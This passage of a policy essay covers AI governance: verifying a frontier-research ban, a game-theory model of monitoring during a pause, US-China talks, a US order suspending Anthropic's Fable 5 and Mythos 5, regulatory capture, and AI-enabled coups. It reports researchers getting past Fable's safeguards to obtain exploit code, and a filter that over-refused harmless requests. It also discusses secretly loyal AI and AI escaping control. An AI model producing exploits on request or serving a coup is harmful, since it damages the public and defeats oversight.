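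The MIRI draft would also forbid research that makes general AI systems more capable. Scher and colleagues regret this but think it necessary, because better algorithms would otherwise undo the limits on compute. They note that the transformer alone saved as much compute as about two years of ordinary progress, and a similar discovery could come with little warning.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such a ban or make violations less likely. These methods differ greatly in how ready they are and how much they would intrude on people's lives.

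- Whistleblower programmes are mature. Since 2010 the US financial regulator has paid more than $2 billion to people who reported wrongdoing, at 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collected. An AI treaty could add asylum for whistleblowers and their families. This would work best against companies and large projects, where many people know the secret, and less well against a small team of loyal officials.
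- Monitoring chips for forbidden experiments is immature. Software would look for suspicious patterns in a cluster's power use or memory traffic. It might tell training from ordinary use, but a forbidden experiment can look much like a permitted one, and the software can't see chips outside the system.
- Controlled workplaces are intrusive. Researchers at high-risk organisations would work in secured rooms without their own phones or laptops, on computers that recorded what they did. Governments already treat some people who handle state secrets this way, but here the rule might apply to tens of thousands of civilians.

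The last two methods could also miss research done on small clusters. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s provide. MIRI's draft leaves clusters of up to twice that size unmonitored, so someone could do similar work on one of them.

People who continued research despite a legal ban would still have trouble using the results. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, so researchers need big clusters to find out which ones still work. Inspectors could review the code for every large training run and ask where an unfamiliar method came from. The ban itself would also deter most people. Scher guesses that work on frontier AI would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative.

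AI systems that can do research themselves would make the ban much harder to verify. A secret project would need only chips and a copy of a capable model, and would no longer have to recruit people who might reveal it. For this reason, Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge. METR's finding that AI already speeds up Anthropic's work suggests that a treaty signed now would have to cover how people use existing models, something MIRI's draft was partly meant to avoid.

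### Why time to respond runs out

Even an agreement that works at first may not last. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower, and concludes that the longer the pause continues, the less time there is to respond to a secret advance. The paper is a preprint from November 2026, so other researchers have had little time to test it.

The follower makes progress in two ways:

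follower's monthly progress = own research + share of the gap closed by diffusion × gap

Diffusion is what the follower learns from the leader's work. Suppose the leader is 100 units ahead and stops. The follower gains 3.4 units a month from its own research, and diffusion closes 13.3 per cent of the remaining gap. In the first month, it moves at nearly 17 units a month and seems about six months behind. But diffusion adds less as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn. The follower actually needs

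ln(1 + 13.3/3.4) ÷ 0.133 ≈ 12 months

to catch up. This is a simplified version of the model, with figures chosen to match its starting point, a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time based on the AI Futures Project's estimates.

Next, he gives each country a payoff for every outcome. Before the cost of monitoring, each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other never responds, and the one that waits gets 0.6. If the other side discovers the advance in time, it restarts its own programme and both end up with the payoff from racing. A country will keep its promise if

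2.5 ≥ chance of getting caught × 1.0 + chance of getting away with it × 3.2

Cheating becomes unattractive once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 32 per cent, so monitors don't need to catch every violation. At that threshold, however, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

How much monitoring this takes depends on the time available. If monitors would uncover a secret advance at an average rate of m times a month, their chance of doing so within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Reaching 32 per cent requires

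m ≥ 0.383 ÷ w

In Gan's model, halving the time countries have to discover and answer a secret advance doubles the monitoring needed to deter cheating. Gan assumes that monitoring at level m costs each country 27 × m, and that cooperating is worth 1.5 more than racing (2.5 − 1.0). Cooperation requires that the necessary monitoring cost neither country more than it gains from cooperating. With these numbers, the time to discover and answer an advance must be at least 6.9 months.

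The two rival states have 12 months at the start. But both keep adding chips during the pause, and compute doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later will move faster.

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff left from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
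| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, the countries would do better to race, with a payoff of 1.0 each, than to pay for enough monitoring, even though the gap in capability between them is the same as on the first day. Before then, cooperation is possible but not certain, because both will race if each expects the other to.

### How much to trust the 18.9 months

The figure depends mostly on numbers that nobody has measured. Gan says the values he assigns to survival and strategic control, which determine the payoffs, are not based on evidence. The cost of monitoring is also an illustrative number.

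| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, when the end of the planned 36-month pause is near |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never possible |
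| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |

Gan also assumes that the leader loses something important as soon as the follower overtakes it. In his scenario, a leader that did nothing for the full 36 months would still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, because it has so much more compute. If all that matters is who builds that AI first, the follower gains nothing from a secret advance and the 18.9 months don't apply. The 18.9 months might apply if a temporary lead could win a war or cripple the other country's networks.

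The model treats growth in compute as given, but a treaty could limit it. If neither country added chips, the follower's catch-up time would stay at 12 months and the time to respond would stop shrinking. MIRI's plan to keep chips in declared buildings would also slow a secret programme. The programme would have to use hidden chips, since inspectors would quickly notice if a country took over a monitored cluster. In Gan's model, research speed rises only with the square root of compute, so a programme with a quarter of the chips does its own research half as fast. In the simplified example, that lengthens the catch-up from 12 months to about 16.

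The exact date is therefore not very useful, but the argument behind it is. A long agreement that lets computing power keep growing needs better monitoring every year. That is a problem for the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040.

### Is detection quick enough?

Sceptics doubt that anyone could enforce such a deal. Secret sites might escape detection, no world police force could punish a great power, and cheating might bring an enormous advantage. The usual reply is that inspectors needn't find everything. They only have to find a serious violation early enough for the other side to do something about it:

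time to detect + time to respond < time the violator needs

The United States used this kind of reasoning in nuclear arms control. A 1989 American assessment of verification for the START treaty distinguished between gathering information, judging whether cheating mattered militarily, and taking countermeasures in time.

In Gan's example, a country that takes seven months to respond (five to detect a secret programme and two to restart its own) would be in time at month 12 of the pause, when the follower needs 8.6 months, but too late at month 24. A treaty could address this by requiring faster detection each year or by ending before the margin disappears.

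The reply works best for large training runs, which need many chips and take weeks or months. It is weaker for research, because a discovery takes up little space and a spy could steal it in a day. It also requires a credible threat to restart the race if the other side cheats. The threat is credible only if the country making it would rather race than wait, and a government that thinks racing will probably end in disaster may not. When Gan uses his scenario's estimate of an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe from racing, he finds that the threat isn't credible for the first six months, so no amount of monitoring can deter cheating during that time. It becomes credible only after safety research has made a race less dangerous.

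Inspectors who can see enough to check a cluster may also learn trade or military secrets, so a government may refuse access even if it isn't cheating. A right to inspect may also go unused. Scher notes that no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The sceptics are probably right to doubt a decades-long halt that includes research, at least with today's methods. Their doubts are less convincing for an agreement of a year or two that covers only the largest training runs and limits new chips. Inspectors could find most of the facilities that matter, and each side would have some time to react if the other cheated.

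### Where the talks between Washington and Beijing stand

The two governments are a long way from either kind of agreement, but they have started to talk. Officials held a first round of talks about AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI again during trade talks in September 2026 (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). At a summit in Washington a few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) and announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Beijing called the dialogue an "important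 pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

In November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the aims of a new AI dialogue between the US and China. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as saying that the countries expect to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". They are also setting up a direct line to warn each other about serious incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* adds that he wanted no illusions about the two countries' differences.

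Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI but didn't settle what superintelligence means, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said the next day that they would create some joint safety mechanisms (TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*). It is unclear whether officials have held a separate formal session of the dialogue.

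The most specific commitment concerns war. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a broader statement from Xi, reported by the Chinese state news agency, calling on both countries to keep AI under human control. A promise about military decisions doesn't limit how capable AI may become, and a rival would find it very hard to check whether a human had approved an operation.

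None of these reported commitments caps training, requires chips to be counted or allows inspections. The incident line and the exchange of testing methods resemble the early confidence-building stage that MIRI's researchers describe. But at the Shenzhen meeting Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent still calls an American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and the dispute over chip exports remains unresolved. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

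## Whether such controls concentrate power

An agreement strict enough to stop dangerous AI training would give someone a great deal of power over everyone else's computing. Some critics fear that this power would go to the state, others that it would go to the leading AI companies, and many governments fear that it would go to the few countries that control the chips.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

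*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by Nick Bostrom, contains the most developed version of Suleyman's worry that frightened governments will watch everyone. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes largely to luck.

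He asks what would have happened if physics had allowed people to make nuclear bombs at home from everyday materials. If N people have the means to cause a catastrophe and each has a probability p of doing so in a given year, then

chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With a million such people and a one-in-a-million chance for each, the combined chance is 63 per cent a year. Police who stopped 99 per cent of attempts would reduce it to about 1 per cent a year, but that is still 63 per cent over a century, so ordinary policing is not nearly enough against a technology like this.

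Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, police cannot reliably prevent crimes, no world authority can solve the worst problems between states, and people's motives vary so much that a few would use any weapon. He also describes dangers that don't come from lone attackers, such as a weapon that rewards whichever state strikes first. He concludes that surviving every such technology would require extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. He illustrates the policing with a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear while software and officials looked for suspicious behaviour.

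Bostrom presents the hypothesis as unproven and doesn't propose issuing the collars. He says that even if the hypothesis is true, it gives only one reason for such measures, and other reasons might outweigh it. He also warns that a surveillance system held in reserve is dangerous, because someone may later switch it on.

Some critics think the danger of totalitarianism is larger than the one Bostrom wants to prevent. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), which appeared before Bostrom's paper, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that a totalitarian world government could last an extremely long time because it would have no foreign rivals. He guessed that one had a 5 per cent chance of arising within a thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. In a 2021 essay for Aeon, Émile Torres cited Bostrom's surveillance proposal as an example of where longtermism, the view that the distant future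 matters enormously, can lead. Bostrom's hypothesis is also very hard to test, since a long run of harmless technologies is little evidence about those not yet invented.

A less drastic remedy is to reduce N in the formula. If only 1,000 people can get the means, the chance of an attack falls to 0.1 per cent a year without anyone being under surveillance. Choke points reduce N by letting a regulator watch a few chip factories and large data centres instead of people's homes. Bostrom's argument for surveillance is therefore weak when applied to frontier training and much stronger when applied to a dangerous model that anyone can download. But officials who control a few companies can still affect hundreds of millions of people, as the US government showed in June 2026.

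### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the requirement applied worldwide "until further notice", with criminal and civil penalties for violations. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

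Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains the two legal provisions Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The Commerce Department's regulations also let it require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, or used the military intelligence rule to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. In three published opinions, it had also advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

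Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. In one case, it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says it gave the same task to eight other models and all of them, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, produced the same demonstration. Anthropic ran this test itself, and the order concerned its own product, but if the result is correct, foreign attackers could already get elsewhere anything the order kept from them.

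On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the rest of the order on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also refused harmless programming requests more often. The company had also promised the government early access to powerful new models, staff to help test them and a significant amount of computing power.

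Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The president's executive order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary scheme for working with developers before release. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI, which was preparing GPT-5.6 at the time, to limit the model to vetted partners. OpenAI agreed to start that way, and it had good reason to, because it had just seen its competitor's best product disappear overnight.

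The US government can evidently stop a frontier model within hours, without a new law or an off switch in the chips. That is partly reassuring for anyone who wants a brake on AI. The way officials used this power is much less reassuring, because they gave Anthropic no written explanation, prior hearing, end date or standard to meet.

The company's earlier quarrels with the government make this worse. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans (News Ghana, *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models*). Bove adds that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. None of this proves that the June order was a punishment. The Amazon report was real, and officials who heard that someone had got past the safeguards on a model with strong hacking abilities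 might reasonably have acted before checking the details. But because they gave no reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the decision was about safety or politics.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair process set out in law. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and a company in that position has a strong incentive to please officials who can turn off its product.

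### Do the rules protect the leading companies?

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. Much of the cost of complying with AI rules is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose testing and audits cost every developer $5 million a year. That would be 0.01 per cent of revenue for a developer with revenue of $50 billion, and half for one with $10 million.

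David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he later predicted that models would queue for testing before release as American drivers queue for licences. In Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Yao Xu and Guo Borui reach a similar conclusion from a Chinese point of view. They point out that Anthropic already pays for extensive tests under its own policy, so a legal requirement would cost it little extra, while start-ups, universities and open-source developers would face a large new expense.

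A slowdown might also be profitable. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption*, Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, says most business customers don't use the newest models. Developers could save billions on training and earn more from the models they already have. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after Amodei proposed a speed limit in November, according to Reuters figures cited in Parekh's *AI* (2026). A single morning's trading is weak evidence, since the shares had dipped below their initial price the week before and investors may have been reacting to something else.

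Capture can also happen through careers. Karpf asks who will pay the evaluators who work inside AI companies, where he has seen entry-level jobs advertised at around $400,000 a year. He expects that an evaluator doing similar work for a fifth of that salary will eventually apply for a job at the company.

Some evidence from other industries suggests that regulation favours large companies. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, tracks more than 27,000 websites after Europe's data protection law took effect in May 2018. It reports that a week later, websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent, mainly benefiting Google and Facebook. Most of the effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, although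 it persisted in advertising. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that, from the printing press to ChatGPT, fear of new technology has led to laws that entrench established companies. Like Suleyman's history of technologies that spread, it relies on examples the author selected.

The European law applied to companies of every size, but the heavier duties in California and New York, and the audits in Illinois, apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. Under such a law, the developer with $10 million in the example would pay nothing for audits. This answers much of the complaint about start-ups, as long as legislators keep the exemption and raise the revenue threshold with inflation.

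Amodei wrote in November that the regulation his company supports applies "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". Hot Air repeats the objection that a bill Anthropic has circulated in Congress sets the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁵ FLOP, about 1 per cent of the compute now used to train the largest models. That would be a serious problem if compute were the only test, but Anthropic's published proposal also sets a minimum for AI revenue or research spending that few small companies would reach.

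Large AI companies have sometimes opposed regulation. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and Anthropic had mixed views. If such rules clearly protected market leaders, more of them would probably have supported the bill. This argument is weaker now that OpenAI and Anthropic both want binding rules.

The capture argument seems strongest for open-weight models. Revenue exemptions do little for these models because the developers of the most capable ones, such as Meta and Alibaba, are far too large to qualify. These developers also cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, so a regulator with the power to order recalls would have reason to forbid its release. Small companies and universities that build on these models would then lose a cheap alternative to Anthropic and OpenAI, even though the law did not apply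 to them. Freedom Bunker puts the price advantage of Chinese open-weight models at up to 30-fold.

Details can also decide who gains from a rule. If a waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier, the leader has to wait while its competitors catch up. If it applies whenever a company improves on its own previous model, everyone waits and the leader keeps its lead. Legislators can check such effects more easily than they can judge Amodei's sincerity. A company may profit from a rule that also makes people safer. For example, careful DNA suppliers would profit from compulsory screening.

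### Countries without chips

If the United States hosts about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters and China another 15 per cent, the rest of the world has about a tenth. Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI, with hardly any in Africa or South America. Money and electricity explain most of this inequality, so it would exist without export controls. But controls may also prevent countries that can afford the hardware from buying it.

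Several governments have objected. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework put 17 of the European Union's 27 members among the countries whose chip purchases it limited. Two European commissioners responded that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on building AI capacity in poorer countries, with more than 140 co-sponsors. The resolution called for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment. China had an obvious interest in this wording, but the number of co-sponsors suggests that many other countries shared the concern.

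Access to finished models can be just as unequal. The June order restricted access by nationality, so a Canadian engineer in California would have lost it while an American colleague kept it. Anthropic gave its earlier model, Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* reports that the company was still discussing access with a handful of Indian organisations in June. An Indian bank has as much reason to fear hackers as an American one, but a company in San Francisco and officials in Washington decided which of them got help first.

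In his June essay, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips freely among members and deny them to adversaries. Countries that met its standards could join later, and he hopes every country eventually will. Yao and Guo object that this ties technical standards to ideology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty at least promised civil nuclear technology to every member that gave up the bomb, whatever its form of government. A treaty on AI would probably need a comparable offer, such as guaranteed computing time for hospitals and universities. Without one, excluded countries would have little reason to help catch smugglers or report secret data centres.

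### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the whole approach is wrong. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly. They use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, including export controls, licences for developers and bans on open-weight models. They have three main objections to these policies.

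- Nonproliferation is hard to enforce. Knowledge of how to build models is widespread and the cost keeps falling, so the restrictions have to become more and more intrusive to keep working.
- It makes society more fragile. If only a few companies may build powerful models, everyone depends on them, and one flaw or one corrupt decision affects all their customers at once.
- It puts the defence in the wrong place. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email filter can look at the sender and the link.

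Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They recommend better cybersecurity, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and support for open models, so that defenders have them too. They point out that automated tools for finding software flaws have historically helped defenders more than attackers, since a company can run them before releasing its product. Most of these measures would be useful even if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about the speed of AI progress, and none requires a powerful new regulator.

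Defences take time to put in place. In the PYMNTS article, Ben Colman, whose company detects AI-generated fraud, says new attacks spread within weeks while defence moves "at the speed of procurement". Defending against biological attacks is probably harder still, because software companies can send out a repair overnight but vaccines need trials and factories. Amodei thinks attackers have a strong advantage in biology. Narayanan and Kapoor would also have to change their advice if AI could escape human control, a possibility they consider speculative.

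Restricting a technology can buy time to build resilience. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find more than ten thousand flaws in networks that people believed were highly secure. Anthropic withheld the model from the public, which gave some defenders a chance to repair the flaws first. Suleyman wants a delay to serve a similar purpose. Such a restriction works best if it is short and many defenders get early access.

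### Power without controls

Leaving AI alone could also concentrate power. If a company automates its research before anyone else and its work then goes s times as fast as its rivals', its lead after t months is

lead = initial lead + (s − 1) × t

A lead of three months grows to 15 months after a year if the company moves twice as fast, and to 27 if it moves three times as fast. The formula assumes that rivals neither speed up nor copy anything. Anthropic has warned, in a passage Goldstein quotes, that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead".

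Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) why such a lead could be politically dangerous. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers, officials and engineers, and many of them may refuse. A leader with an obedient AI workforce would need far fewer people. The danger increases if a small group has exclusive access to the strongest systems, or if someone secretly trains them to be loyal to one person. This applies to presidents as much as to chief executives. Amodei, who runs one of these companies, worries that AI will become too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies.

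So far, no company has pulled far ahead of the others. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Amodei says American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google also reports early signs of AI improving itself, so rivals are apparently speeding up too. For now, competition limits the leader's power.

A ban on releasing powerful models can further concentrate power, because the developer keeps using a system that nobody else has. Freedom Bunker relays a claim by unnamed insiders that Anthropic and OpenAI already have unreleased models far more capable than anything they sell. Making developers wait before using such a model to build its successor would slow the leading developer, and evaluators embedded in the company would let outsiders see what it was doing. A government that only wants to avoid concentrating power therefore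 has more reason to regulate research inside the companies than to restrict what they sell.

### Safeguards on the regulator

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. The warning is fair, but the complaint is not quite accurate. In his June essay, Amodei proposes letting the government block a model only over four named risks and adding protections against favouritism. Writers on AI policy have suggested several further safeguards, most of which other fields have tried.

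Narrow legal limits have worked reasonably well for medicines. The US health secretary can suspend a drug's approval immediately only if the drug presents an "imminent hazard" to public health, and the manufacturer then gets an expedited hearing. A secretary used this power against the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977, and officials have rarely used it since. An AI law could use the same structure, with a list of risks and a required level of evidence for each. But officials can stretch narrow wording, as US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did when he turned a rule about spies from certain countries into a worldwide licence requirement, so the limits depend on courts that can enforce them.

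Judicial review is a familiar check on government power, but it is weak for export controls, where it would matter most. The 2018 export control act exempts decisions under it from the ordinary law on challenging government agencies, so challengers can mostly claim only that officials violated the constitution or exceeded their authority. Legion LegalTech, an American Fable customer, sued the government over the order on 23 June, The Next Web (2026) reports. The company argued, among other things, that the order went beyond the act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the order a week later.

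When officials withdraw a decision that is being challenged, the court may find that it has nothing left to decide. In *United States Ordnance, Inc. v. Department of State* (2007), an appeals court dismissed a gun maker's case as moot and vacated the lower court's judgment after the State Department stopped refusing its export licences. The government also argued mootness in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), a dispute over export rules for files that let people print guns. Officials can therefore impose an order, obtain concessions and withdraw the order before a judge rules.

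A better law would let the government act at once but require it to justify the order to a judge within days. Ordinary American courts already work this way. A restraining order that a federal judge issues without hearing the other side normally lapses after 14 days unless the judge extends it. On that timetable, Anthropic would have got its hearing by 26 June. Amodei would also give anyone facing government action the right to use AI as capable as the government's own.

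Expiry dates on broader powers have a mixed record. In 2001 the Patriot Act gave American agencies 16 surveillance powers that were due to end in 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006, and the other two lapsed only in 2020. National emergencies in the United States expire after a year unless the president renews them, and presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 more than forty times. An expiry date is more useful if renewal requires a new vote and new evidence. Expiry dates would suit compute thresholds and waiting periods especially well, because better algorithms will make the original limits and durations obsolete.

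Shared control keys already exist outside AI. The organisation that manages the internet's address system keeps a master key that it can use only when at least three of seven outside volunteers are present. The arrangement has worked since 2010, apart from mishaps such as a jammed safe that delayed one session for several days in 2020. Unlike these volunteers, rival governments would have reason to obstruct one another, so dividing a key for AI chips among them would limit abuse but might also stop anyone from acting in an emergency.

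Public reporting is the least expensive of these safeguards and the easiest to adopt now. American judges and prosecutors have had to report wiretaps in criminal cases since 1968, and the courts publish the totals every year. An AI regulator could publish every order within a few days, with the reasons, legal basis and end date, leaving out only technical details that would help an attacker. The public learned of the June order because Anthropic announced it, and learned the letter's wording because Bloomberg obtained a copy. A smaller company that was afraid of the government might not have announced it.
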